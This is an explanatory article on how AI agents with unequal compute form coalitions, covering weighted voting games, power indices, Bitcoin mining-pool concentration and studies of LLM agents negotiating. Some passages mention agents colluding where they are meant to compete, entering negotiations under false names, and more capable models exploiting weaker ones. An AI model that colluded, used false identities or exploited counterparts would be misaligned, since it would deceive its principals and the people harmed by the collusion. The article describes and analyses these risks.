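# How coalitions form among AI agents with unequal compute or resources

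## Joint decisions among AI agents with unequal compute

A coalition forms when some members of a group agree to act together, usually because none of them can get what it wants alone. Here the members are AI agents, which are software systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions, often on behalf of a person or a firm. They differ in what they can contribute, including compute, or processing capacity. One agent may have the use of thousands of processors and another a few dozen. A large computation needs a certain amount of hardware to run, and a proposal needs a certain amount of support to pass. When no agent can reach such a threshold alone but several different groups could, the agents have to settle who joins whom and who gets what.

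In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) described groups of AI agents that already traded million-dollar assets or recommended actions to military commanders, though they called such groups relatively rare at the time. They also listed "agentic inequality" among the ethical problems. More recently, *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) modeled coalitions among agents built on large language models. Each agent in the model has a capability profile, which is a list of its test scores in several domains. In one example, three agents have top scores of 0.68, 0.65 and 0.76 in three different domains, so each has something to offer that the others lack. Inequality in a single resource such as compute is simpler, because all the agents hold the same kind of thing in different amounts.

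Cooperation here means only that each agent is willing to make an agreement that leaves it better off than no agreement would. The agents need not share a goal or care about one another. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) uses the term "mixed motives" for such situations, in which interests are partly aligned and partly in conflict. It places them in a broad middle between pure common interest and pure conflict, the extreme at which cooperation is impossible. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a company's founders, who all want the company to succeed but would each like a larger share of the profit.

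The mathematician John Nash added a further condition in 1953, which Damiani describes in *Theory of Games and Formal Political Theory* (2026). Nash called a bargaining situation cooperative if the parties can discuss it, agree on a joint plan and count on the agreement being enforceable, meaning that no party can break it later. Firms have contracts and courts to enforce their agreements. Whether AI agents have anything comparable depends on the system they run in, and Hammond and colleagues include trouble with credible commitments among their seven risk factors for multi-agent systems.

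A coalition that forms smoothly can still harm someone. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and "collusion" for unwanted cooperation, such as between agents that are supposed to compete in a market. The same bargain could avoid conflict and amount to collusion.

### Four agents and a quota of 51

In a hypothetical group of four agents, A, B, C and D have 41, 24, 20 and 15 units of compute. A decision needs the support of agents holding at least 51 of the 100 units.

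The standard model for joint decisions among agents with unequal compute is the weighted voting game. Each agent has a weight, here its compute, and a coalition wins if its members' weights sum to at least the quota q, the total needed to make the decision or complete the task. A winning coalition S has value v(S) = 1, and a losing one has value v(S) = 0.

A coalition's value is either 0 or 1. Games with this property are called simple games, and the mathematician Lloyd Shapley described them, in *Simple Games* (1954), as games where each coalition "either wins outright or is completely impotent". B and C together hold 44 units and get 0, the same as D gets with 15 units. A coalition that exceeds the threshold gets no more than one that just meets it.

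No agent in the example wins alone; A falls ten units short. That leaves eleven coalitions of two or more.

| Coalition | Total weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 65 | wins, minimal |
| A, C | 61 | wins, minimal |
| A, D | 56 | wins, minimal |
| B, C | 44 | loses |
| B, D | 39 | loses |
| C, D | 35 | loses |
| A, B, C | 85 | wins |
| A, B, D | 80 | wins |
| A, C, D | 76 | wins |
| B, C, D | 59 | wins, minimal |
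| A, B, C, D | 100 | wins |

A minimal winning coalition is a winning coalition that loses if any one member leaves. In the example, these are AB, AC, AD and BCD. The other four winning coalitions each have at least one member they could lose and still win. Since adding a member never turns a winning coalition into a losing one, the minimal winning coalitions are enough to identify all the others. *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (Kaniovski and Kurz, 2018) defines a game by its minimal winning coalitions for that reason. Because the quota of 51 is more than half of 100, two coalitions with no members in common can never both win. With a quota of 40, A would win alone, and so would B, C and D together.

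An agent is pivotal in a winning coalition if its departure turns that coalition into a losing one. In ABC, A is pivotal because B and C hold only 44 units without it. B is not, because A and C still hold 61. In the coalition of all four, no agent is pivotal, because any three of them hold at least 59 units. Some papers describe the same change in terms of arrival instead of departure. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014), for example, calls a player pivotal for a losing coalition if the player's arrival turns it into a winning one.

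A veto agent belongs to every winning coalition, so nothing happens without it. A null agent, which Aziz and colleagues call a "dummy", is pivotal in no coalition, so its presence never changes the outcome. The example contains neither. A comes closest to a veto, but B, C and D can win without it, and even D is pivotal in AD and BCD. If the quota rises to 60 and the compute stays the same, AD (56) and BCD (59) fall short. The only minimal winning coalitions are then AB and AC, which makes A a veto agent and D a null agent, even though D still owns 15 per cent of the compute.

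At the original quota A is an apex agent, meaning it wins with any one other agent and loses only if all the others unite against it. Montero's (1999) *Noncooperative Bargaining in Apex Games and the Kernel* describes the minor players' predicament in such a game. B, C and D could band together, but each then risks one of the other two accepting a tempting offer from A. Or they can compete to join A, which lets A play them off against one another. Montero quotes experimenters who in 1979 thought that apex games might become for larger groups what the prisoner's dilemma, a two-person conflict between trust and self-interest, is for pairs.

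The four-player apex game is also a hard case. Karos (2013), in *Coalition Formation in General Apex Games Under Monotonic Power Indices*, cites a 1979 result on simple games with at most four players in which two separate coalitions cannot both win. If the members of a coalition divide its gain by a standard power index (a number that measures how often an agent is pivotal), the four-player apex game is the only one of these games with no stable coalition. Whatever coalition forms, some of its members can do better in a different one. A method that copes with this game should therefore have less trouble with most other games of the same size.

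### Why the weights mislead

B has 60 per cent more compute than D, but the two are equivalent in this game, meaning that either can replace the other in any coalition without changing the result. There are four cases to check: B and D each lose alone, lose with C (44 and 35 units respectively), win with A, and win with A and C together. C is equivalent to both by the same reasoning.

The same coalitions therefore win if A has a weight of 2, the others have a weight of 1 each, and the quota is 3. Montero uses this form for apex games in general, giving the apex player n − 2 votes and every minor player one in a game with n players, where a majority takes n − 1 votes. Kaniovski and Kurz point out that any weighted game can be represented by infinitely many lists of weights. The quota can also vary. If the weights are the original amounts of compute, any quota above 44 and up to 56 gives the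 same winning coalitions as the quota of 51.

Some of the equivalent lists look very different from the original. If A holds 27 units and the others hold 25, 24 and 24, A is an apex agent because it can reach the quota of 51 with any one of the others, while no two of the others can reach it together. A is also an apex agent if it holds 49 units and the others hold 47, 2 and 2, and the agent with 47 units is then in the same position as the agents with 2. Of the 156,849 ways to divide 100 whole units among four agents so that each gets at least one, 35,696, or about 23 per cent, make one of the four an apex agent at this quota.

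The best-known illustration comes from parliaments. Bachrach and colleagues describe a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 49 each, a third holds 2, and a majority requires 50. Any two parties can govern, so the smallest has as many ways into government as the largest. The researchers expect it to bargain for far more than 2 per cent of the budget. Kaniovski and Kurz give a similar example with four parties, which have 47, 46, 5 and 2 votes, and a quota of 51. Any two of the first three parties can win, so the party with 5 votes has as much influence as the party with 47. The party with 2 votes is a null agent, meaning that its votes never change the outcome.

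In a weighted game, an agent with more weight may be no better placed than an agent with less, but it is never worse placed, because it can take the smaller agent's place in any coalition.

### From parliaments to software

Simple games and the theory of weighted voting go back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* appeared in 1944. Damiani considers the analysis of coalitions the book's most distinctive contribution. An agreement is pointless between two players with opposed interests, because one can gain only what the other loses, but when there are three players, two of them can profit by combining. The book already included the apex game, in which, as Karos notes, the apex player was called the "chief player".

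Economists were slow to take up the coalition theory. Damiani's explanation, which still has some force, is that the theory was hard to use for advice or prediction, largely because real situations rarely fit a well-specified game. Political scientists found it more useful. In 1954 Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik published a formal measure of voting power in a political science journal, and in 1962 the political scientist William Riker built *The Theory of Political Coalitions* on part of the 1944 framework. The model suits legislatures unusually well because anyone can count the seats and the rules fix the majority. Even there, Kaniovski and Kurz note, party discipline has to be absolute, or a party's members will not vote as a block. They find a similar structure in shareholder meetings and in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

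Researchers on multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies several programs acting in one environment, then replaced the votes with resources. Aziz and colleagues describe a version in which the weights can represent the time, money or battery power that agents contribute, and the quota can represent the amount a task requires. Simple games also cover rules based on rank. Hameed's *Simple Games with Applications to Secret Sharing Schemes* starts from activities that a group can undertake only if enough agents, or senior enough agents, take part.

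Bachrach and colleagues turned the model into a game that AI agents can play. Each agent has a weight that represents its share of the resources a task requires. In each round, one agent proposes a team and a way to divide one unit of reward among its members. If everyone on the proposed team accepts, the game ends and the members receive their agreed shares. If anyone refuses, the game goes to another round with a proposer picked at random. Agreements are binding, and agents outside the winning team get nothing.

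### What the model takes for granted

One assumption carried over from models of parliaments is that weights stay fixed while the agents bargain. A party cannot simply buy seats between elections, but an agent might rent more compute, lend some to a partner, or enter the negotiation under two names. Aziz and colleagues consider the use of false names virtually impossible to detect in open, anonymous environments such as the internet.

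The other assumption is that the winners divide a prize of fixed size, so one member's larger share is another's loss. The coalitions AB and ABCD would then have the same amount to distribute. This is plausible for control of a government or a contract with a set fee, but much less so when the quality of the work depends on who does it. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, a coalition's value is a function of its members' capabilities, so changing a partner can change the size of the prize.

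Predicting a coalition of unequal agents therefore starts with whether compute adds up towards a threshold, as votes do. If it does, the next step is to work out which agents are pivotal and how often, since raw weights are a poor guide. It is then necessary to predict which agents will join forces and how they will share the prize. The classic starting point for predicting who joins is Riker's size principle, which holds that winners keep their coalition no larger than victory requires. These predictions come from theory, so they need to be compared with what AI agents do when researchers let them bargain. Before anyone relies on the answer, they should also check whether the deal would survive without enforcement, whether the weights can change, and whether a larger coalition would create more value to divide.

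## Deciding whether compute works as voting weight

Compute can affect a joint decision in three ways. A rule can give each agent votes in proportion to its compute. A task can need a certain amount of compute, which several agents have to pool. Or compute can make an agent more capable, so that it gets its way more often when it negotiates. Votes and pooled resources give a weighted voting game directly, because both can be added up. Negotiating skill can't be added up this way, since two agents that bargain badly don't equal one that bargains well. Skill also doesn't change how much compute agents hold, so B and C still have 44 units between them, short of 51, however well they negotiate.

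### Votes in proportion to compute

In the digital currency Bitcoin, influence follows computing power. Computers called miners maintain a shared ledger without a central bookkeeper. They compete to add the next block of transactions by guessing the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the winner collects new bitcoins and fees. This method is called proof of work because a valid answer is evidence that the miner did the computation. A miner's chance of finding the next block is proportional to its share of the hashrate, which *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) defines as the number of hash functions (in effect, guesses) that all the machines in a network compute per second.

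When two versions of a proof-of-work ledger conflict, the computers on the network accept the one that took more work to produce, without a formal vote. A group with most of the hashrate can therefore outpace everyone else and decide which transactions count.

The quota is normally half the hashrate. *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (2026) derives it as 1/(1 + μB), where B is the ten-minute target time between blocks and μ is the rate at which the network finds blocks while mining. If miners never pause, μB equals 1 and the quota is one half. If low fees led honest miners to switch off for an average of two minutes per block, an attacker who kept mining would need only about 44 per cent. *Mind the Gap in the Mining Game* (2026) found no deliberate pauses of this kind in Bitcoin, so the quota there is still one half.

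This threshold is less strict than the one in the four-agent example. A group above it is certain to overtake the others eventually, but a smaller group can sometimes do so by luck. According to b10c's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025), a pool with 40 per cent of the hashrate has a roughly even chance of outpacing all the others for six blocks. The weighted voting game is therefore a good model of lasting control over the ledger but a poor model of a single attack.

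Voting weight is also the wrong model of a miner's ordinary income, because a miner with 1 per cent of the hashrate finds about 1 per cent of the blocks over time, with or without partners. The model is plausible for control. *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) attributes a miner's power to being pivotal in a coalition that can control the network, and argues that a unit of hashrate is worth more inside such a coalition than outside it.

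Most miners work through pools, which combine their members' hashrate. The Nakamoto coefficient is a common measure of how concentrated this makes the network. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) defines it as the smallest number of participants who together account for at least 51 per cent of the total. For A, B, C and D the coefficient is 2, because A and B together hold 65 units.

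In Bitcoin, it takes at least three mining pools to form a majority of the computing power. In October 2026, Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* put Foundry USA at 26.59 per cent, AntPool at 21.03 and F2Pool at 16.37. The two largest together had 47.62 per cent, and the three largest had 63.99. These shares come from 1,008 blocks, about a week's worth, so chance alone could move the top two's total by a percentage point or two. But a majority also took three pools about 20,000 blocks earlier, when Hashrate Index had Foundry at 31.62 per cent and AntPool at 15.32. *Mind the Gap in the Mining Game* gives the largest pool about 24.6 per cent, so no two pools could have a majority on its figures either.

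*Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* points out that the coefficient gives no information about participants outside the smallest majority. This is a serious gap for predicting coalitions. On the October figures, Foundry and AntPool could reach 51 per cent with any one of the next six pools. Luxor, with 3.47 per cent, could complete their majority just as well as F2Pool. Foundry, F2Pool and ViaBTC could also reach 51 per cent without AntPool. Foundry is in all seven possible three-pool majorities, but it is not a veto agent, because the other pools together have more than 73 per cent.

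The count also depends on who is treated as one agent. Pools generally decide which transactions go into their blocks, and b10c noted that several smaller pools were sending out block templates very similar to AntPool's. They were suspected of relaying AntPool's work under their own names. On that assumption, AntPool's group and Foundry had controlled 60 to 70 per cent of the hashrate over the previous two years. If the pools on b10c's list were still relaying AntPool's work in October 2026, the group would have had about 32 per cent and could have formed a majority with Foundry alone, which would make the coefficient 2. The same problem arises when the model is applied to AI agents and one operator runs several of them.

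### Tasks that need pooled compute

Agents that pool compute for a task don't need a voting rule to set the threshold, because a computation that takes 51 units at once cannot run on fewer. The weighted voting game fits as long as the agents' compute is interchangeable and adds up without loss. But machines in different places use some of their capacity to exchange data.

If every coalition loses 10 per cent of its compute to coordination, A and D have 50.4 usable units and fall short, while B, C and D still succeed with 53.1. A can win with B or C but not with D, so it is no longer an apex agent. If losses instead grow with group size, at 8 per cent for pairs and 15 per cent for groups of three, A and D just succeed with 51.5 units, but B, C and D fail with 50.2. A then becomes a veto agent, even though each agent has the same compute as before.

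Many computations also have no natural quota, because less compute only makes them slower. A deadline can set a quota. A job of 510 unit-hours takes 51 units if it has to finish in ten hours, but only 42.5 if the agents have twelve. B and C could then do it with 44 units, and A and D could do it at the same time with 56. If there is no deadline and faster is better, a coalition's value rises gradually with its compute, so a model in which coalitions either win or lose does not fit.

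### Compute that improves an agent's bargaining

Extra compute can go into training a larger model or into letting an existing model reason for longer before it answers, which researchers call test-time compute. The evidence that larger models bargain better is much stronger than the evidence that longer reasoning helps.

The broadest study is *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026). They had more than 30 language models play over 5,000 games of three kinds, in which agents divided items, bargained over a treaty or decided which shared projects to fund. They varied the degree of competition and the number of agents, up to ten, and measured capability by LMArena Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. More capable agents increased the joint gain but also took more from weaker ones. The shift from fair to exploitative play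 occurred within the capability range of current models. Choosing a more capable agent can therefore leave the other side worse off even when the joint gain is larger.

Another version of the *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* abstract adds that at high levels of competition, more capability did not steadily bring better results. Results also differed among the three games, though it is less clear how. Zhang and colleagues found that treaty bargaining was more stable under gaps in capability than the other two games. A Princeton thesis with the same title (2026) had found the strongest signs of exploitation in dividing items and in diplomatic accords, while poor coordination limited the shared-budget game more than exploitation did. The thesis measured exploitation against standard fairness benchmarks, such as the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties'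 gains. Its preliminary results with more than two agents suggest that coalitions can sometimes strengthen a capable agent's advantage.

More test-time compute did not reliably improve bargaining in Zhang and colleagues' games. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found much the same in a simulated supply chain, where a buyer who knew the demand for a product negotiated quantity and payment with a seller who did not. When they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the agents reached agreement faster at higher effort, but the buyer's share did not change significantly. Some reasoning may still be better than none. Pairs of GPT-4o-mini agents, which have no reasoning mode, made deals at a loss to one side in 36.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 2.9 per cent for pairs of Gemini-2.5-Flash agents, which have one. GPT-4o-mini was also among the oldest models in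 the study, so its age may partly explain the difference.

Model size is a better predictor. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), models with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got larger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. Liang and Xu found the same pattern among one company's models. When the smaller GPT-5-mini bought from GPT-5.2, it got 35.2 per cent of the gain. When GPT-5.2 was the buyer, it got 52.3 per cent.

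When models from different companies bargained, their rank was a poor guide to how they would divide the gain. When two copies of Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's strongest model in the study, bargained with each other, the buyer got 91.4 per cent of the gain. The main cause seems to have been weak selling, because Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3 per cent when it sold to the leading OpenAI and Google models. Google's Gemini-3-Pro split the gain almost evenly with a copy of itself but took 66.7 per cent as a buyer from the other two models. Swapping which company's model was the seller shifted the division by 7 to 18 percentage points. Liang and Xu conclude that bargaining power is "relational, not intrinsic", so it cannot be a fixed weight that an agent carries from one coalition to another.

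In Liang and Xu's experiments, an instruction in the prompt affected how agents split a deal more than the choice of model did. The instruction told each agent how much of the deal's value it would lose with every further round, and an operator can change it without buying compute. These patience settings accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in the split and model tier for 8 per cent, although all the tested factors together explained only about 15 per cent of the total variation.

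An agent in a strong position, like A, also has to notice its strength and use it. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use such leverage in a house sale. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The researchers varied the strength of one or both sides by changing how urgently they needed a deal and what alternatives they had. With background information about the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios. GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000 whether the seller was strong or weak. The o4-mini model got the direction wrong, with a median of $226,300 for a strong seller and $235,000 for a weak one.

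These results come from four small OpenAI models, each negotiating only with itself. The prompts also described the leverage in words, such as a recession or a growing family, without changing either price limit, so a model that considered only the numbers had no reason to change its offer. The later studies contradict Shah and colleagues' claim that better models do not negotiate better. In Zhu, Cui and colleagues' *PieArena* (2026), GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained students in scenarios from a business school's negotiation course.

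An agent's failure to use what it knows may be harder to fix. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents often worked out their partner's preferences early and accurately but did not reliably use this knowledge to trade one concession for another. An agent could presumably work out that it was pivotal and still accept the terms of one that was not.

### Changing one agent's compute

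We can test whether compute works as voting weight by changing one agent's compute, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the set of coalitions able to decide changes. This includes keeping each agent's model the same, since an agent with more compute might otherwise run a model that negotiates better. The table shows this test for D, with the quota still at 51 units.

| D's compute | Minimal winning coalitions |
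|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | AB, AC |
| 7 to 9 | AB, AC, BCD |
| 10 to 26 | AB, AC, AD, BCD |
| 27 to 30 | AB, AC, AD, BD |
| 31 to 50 | AB, AC, AD, BD, CD |
| 51 or more | AB, AC, D alone |

One small change in compute is not enough to test whether compute works as voting weight. Raising D from 15 units to 20 doesn't change which coalitions can win, so this result alone could wrongly suggest that compute doesn't count. Cutting D to 5 stops AD and BCD from winning and gives A a veto. The test should therefore include large increases and decreases, ideally for each agent, because weights that shift during a negotiation can also cross the points where the set of winning coalitions changes.

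The effect of D buying more hardware also depends on whether the quota is a fixed amount or a share of the total. A computation that needs 51 units still needs 51 after the purchase. Under a rule that requires 51 per cent of all compute, as in mining, the purchase raises the quota too. The four minimal winning coalitions then remain the same if D holds any whole number of units from 5 to 34, compared with 10 to 26 under the fixed quota.

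For pooled tasks, a useful second check is to move compute between two members of a coalition. If A lends D ten units, the pair still has 56, so its ability to do the job should stay the same. If that ability changes, the location of the compute matters as well as the total, and a list of weights will not describe the game.

If D gets better terms as its compute grows, but its compute never affects which coalitions can decide, then compute is working through negotiation and the voting weights must come from something else. Suppose the four agents had one vote each and a decision needed three votes. Doubling D's compute might help it argue its case better, but any three agents could still decide and no two could.

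## Finding which agents are pivotal

In the parliament where three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats, any two can govern together, so each party is pivotal in the two pairs it belongs to and in no other coalition. If power means the ability to change the result, each party has a third of it.

Lecture notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology describe a case from Canada in which the Liberals had 109 seats, the Tories 107, the New Democrats 31 and others 17. The New Democrats could form a majority with either large party, so they had as much power as the Liberals. The 17 others had more than half as many seats as the New Democrats but could not change whether any coalition had a majority.

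The main power indices all measure how often an agent is pivotal, but they differ in which coalitions they count and how they weight them.

### Three power indices

Suppose the agents join a coalition one at a time, and the agent whose arrival brings it up to the quota is the pivotal one. Agent i's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which i is pivotal. For n agents,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

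The sum runs over every coalition S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket equals 1 if adding i turns S from a losing coalition into a winning one, and 0 otherwise.

A, B, C and D can join in 24 orders. At a quota of 51, A is pivotal whenever it joins second or third. If it joins first, it has only 41 units, and if it joins last, the others already have 59. A is therefore pivotal in 12 of the 24 orders, so its index is 1/2. D is pivotal if it joins second, after A, or third, after B and C. That happens in 4 of the 24 orders, so D's index is 1/6. B and C also have an index of 1/6.

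The Banzhaf index ignores the order of joining. Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. If ηᵢ is the number of coalitions in which agent i is pivotal, then

βᵢ = ηᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹

The denominator is the number of coalitions that include i. A is pivotal in six of its eight coalitions, so its value is 3/4. Each of the others is pivotal in two of its eight, so its value is 1/4. These values add up to more than 1, so many authors normalize them by dividing each agent's count by the total for all agents. A then gets 6/12 and the others get 2/12 each, the same as under Shapley–Shubik.

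The Deegan–Packel index counts only minimal winning coalitions. If M is the set of these coalitions, then

δᵢ = (1/|M|) × Σ 1/|S|

where the sum runs over the coalitions S in M that include i. The example has four, AB, AC, AD and BCD. A belongs to the three pairs, so its index is 1/4 × (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2), or 3/8. Each of the others belongs to one pair and to the group of three, which gives 1/4 × (1/2 + 1/3), or 5/24.

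| Agent | Compute | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf | Normalized Banzhaf | Deegan–Packel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41% | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| B | 24% | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 5/24 |
| C | 20% | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 5/24 |
| D | 15% | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 5/24 |

All three indices assign B, C and D equal power. A's share of the power is smaller than its share of the compute under Deegan–Packel, and larger under the other two.

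### What each index assumes about coalitions

As Aziz and colleagues note, the Shapley–Shubik index assumes that every order of joining is equally likely. An agent is then equally likely to find any number of others already in the coalition. The Banzhaf index assumes that every coalition is equally likely, so an agent is most likely to join a medium-sized one, because there are more of those. For example, of the eight groups that A could join, one is empty, three have one member, three have two and one has three.

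The choice of index makes little difference with four agents, but it can matter a great deal in a large group. Suppose one agent has 100 units of compute, 900 agents have one unit each, and the quota is 501. The large agent has a tenth of the compute, and it is pivotal if between 401 and 500 small agents have already joined. Shapley–Shubik treats every number from 0 to 900 as equally likely, so the large agent's index is 100/901, or about 11 per cent. Banzhaf treats each small agent as equally likely to join or stay out, so the number that join is about 450 and nearly always between 401 and 500. The large agent's normalized index is then above 90 per cent.

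*Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2021) examines how far power can diverge from vote share when small agents have one vote each and big agents have several. The big agents' combined power is never more than twice their share of the votes under Shapley–Shubik, and never more than three times their share under Deegan–Packel, but there is no limit under Banzhaf. An individual big agent can still do better at the expense of the others. The big agents' combined power can also be far smaller than their share, with no guaranteed minimum.

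The Banzhaf index also assumes that the coin tosses are independent. Napel's *Voting Power* (2017) shows that when they are, an agent with Banzhaf value β gets the result it voted for with probability 1/2 + β/2, which is 7/8 for A and 5/8 for D. Even a null agent would get the result it voted for half the time, by luck. But AI agents that run on the same model may well vote alike. If B, C and D always vote alike, A is never pivotal, because the three have enough compute to pass a proposal without A, and A cannot pass one without them. A's Banzhaf value then drops from 3/4 to zero, even though no agent's compute has changed.

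Deegan–Packel assumes that agents never take on a partner they don't need, that every minimal winning coalition is equally likely, and that its members split the credit equally. Equal splitting is hard to defend when the members are unequal. The index can also rank a heavier agent below a lighter one. With five agents weighted 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 5, the agent with a weight of 2 gets a Deegan–Packel value of 0.15, while each agent with a weight of 1 gets 0.18, even though the heavier agent could replace a lighter one in any winning coalition without making it lose. Shapley–Shubik gives the heavier agent 0.20 and each lighter one 0.12. In weighted games, according to *Voting power of political parties in the Senate of Chile* (2018), the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices always put the agents in the same order, so neither has this problem.

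Aziz and Paterson (2008) report in *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* that voting-power theorists consider the Banzhaf index the most suitable. Napel finds most debates about the best index futile and sees the indices more as different maps of the same territory. How the agents decide can still guide the choice. If they vote separately on proposals someone else wrote, Banzhaf is closer to what happens. If they build a coalition one partner at a time, Shapley–Shubik is the more natural choice. Deegan–Packel is a useful check when every extra partner has some drawback.

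### How the quota changes power

Changing the quota can shift power as much as changing the agents' compute. The table gives the Shapley–Shubik values for every whole-number quota above half, with compute fixed at 41, 24, 20 and 15.

| Quota | Minimal winning coalitions | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 56 | AB, AC, AD, BCD | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 57 to 59 | AB, AC, BCD | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
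| 60 to 61 | AB, AC | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 62 to 65 | AB, ACD | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| 66 to 76 | ABC, ABD, ACD | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 77 to 80 | ABC, ABD | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| 81 to 85 | ABC | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 86 to 100 | ABCD | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

D loses all its power at a quota of 60, regains some at 62, loses it again at 81, and has as much as A from 86 upwards. A has less power at 57 than at 51 because A and D can no longer win with just the two of them. A has more power at 60 than at any other majority quota because the other three agents can no longer win without it.

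Zick, Skopalik and Elkind proved in *The Shapley Value as a Function of the Quota* that this peak occurs in general. An agent's Shapley–Shubik index is always highest when the quota equals the agent's own weight. It is just as high when the quota is one more than everyone else's combined weight, which is the lowest quota that gives the agent a veto. For A, B, C and D, these veto quotas are 60, 77, 81 and 86. An agent that could choose the quota would therefore want it just above the others' combined weight.

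Power changes much more smoothly with the quota when it is averaged over many possible distributions of weight. In *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019), the largest agent's average power is well above its average weight when the quota is just over half. Its average power then falls steadily as the quota rises, until all the agents have equal power at unanimity. A's power instead goes down, up and down again, so the average is a poor guide to a group whose weights are known.

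Nearly equal compute does not guarantee nearly equal power either. If A has 26 units, B and C have 25 each and D has 24, a quota of 51 gives A five times as much power as D. A can win with B or C, but A and D together have only 50 units. At a quota of 52, any three agents can win and no two can, so all four have equal power. Oren, Filmus and colleagues (2014), in *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting*, found the same sensitivity in larger groups whose weights came from votes cast at random. At most quotas the agents were almost certain to have equal power. But when the quota was close to a small multiple of the average weight, the strongest agent could have roughly twice the power of the weakest.

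An agent's power sometimes matches its share of the weight more closely when there are more agents. In one of Zick and colleagues' examples, with 20 agents of widely varying weights, a middle-ranking agent's power stayed close to its share for quotas from about 25 to 75 per cent of the total weight. In another example with 20 agents, the weights were closer together, and the second-largest agent's power fluctuated considerably as the quota changed.

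A designer who wants power to match compute can use this sensitivity when choosing the quota. In the running example, a quota of 57 comes closest, giving agents with 41, 24, 20 and 15 per cent of the compute about 42, 25, 25 and 8 per cent of the power. When the designer can also set the weights, the search becomes much larger. *Solving Weighted Voting Game Design Problems Optimally* (De Keijzer, Klos and Zhang, 2012) presents an algorithm that goes through every possible weighted game to find the one closest to a chosen distribution of power.

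### What an index hides

Raising the quota from 51 to 67 means that A needs two partners instead of one, but the other three agents can no longer decide without it. The Shapley–Shubik values are the same at both quotas because A is pivotal in two of the four possible places in the order each time. These are second and third at 51, and third and fourth at 67.

The normalized Banzhaf index does distinguish the two cases. At 67 it gives A 2/5 and the others 1/5 each, compared with 1/2 and 1/6 at 51. But normalizing hides how often the group can decide anything at all. Of the 16 possible coalitions, including the empty one, 8 win at 51, 4 win at 67 and 1 wins under unanimity. Aziz and Paterson call this proportion the "power of the collectivity to act". When the rule changes from 51 to unanimity, D's actual chance of being pivotal falls from 1/4 to 1/8, but its normalized share rises from 1/6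 to 1/4 because the total for all four agents falls proportionally more.

An index also doesn't account for what the agents want. Shapley and Shubik's *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954) set out to evaluate power in advance, from the rules alone, partly because a voting system can contain a bias its designers didn't intend. Napel warns that such a measure may not help much in predicting a particular vote, where shared interests and skill at persuasion can matter more than the rules. Gafni and colleagues distinguish influence over decisions from the ability to extract payment for one's support, and an agent with a lot of influence may not get a matching share of the prize.

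An index is therefore safer to read alongside the list of minimal winning coalitions. The list shows that a coalition can win without A at 51 but not at 67, which matters a great deal to anyone negotiating with A.

### Positions of the strongest agent

The agent with the most compute can hold several positions. Which ones it holds depends on its weight w, the smallest agent's weight s, the total weight W and the quota q.

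| Position | Condition | When A holds it, for quotas above half |
|---|---|---|
| Sole decider | w ≥ q and W − w < q | Never, with 41 units |
| Veto agent | w < q and W − w < q | 60 or more |
| Apex agent | w < q, w + s ≥ q, W − w ≥ q and W − w − s < q | 51 to 56 |
| No stronger than the rest | All agents have equal power | 86 or more |

A sole decider, which the literature calls a dictator, can win alone and block everyone else. It must have more than half of all the compute. An agent that can win alone, as A can at a quota of 40, is not a sole decider if the others can also win without it.

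A veto gives an agent no advantage over others that also have one. Gafni and colleagues give the example of a big agent one unit short of the quota and a small agent with one unit. Both have a veto, so their power is equal, whether the big agent has 9 units or 999. At a quota of 77, A has no advantage over B because both have a veto, and at 86 every agent has one.

The choice of index also matters when several agents each have a veto and others have none. Napel represents the United Nations Security Council as a weighted game with a quota of 39, in which the five permanent members each have a weight of 7 and the ten non-permanent members each have a weight of 1. A permanent member has about 105 times the power of a non-permanent member by the Shapley–Shubik index, but about 10 times by the Banzhaf index.

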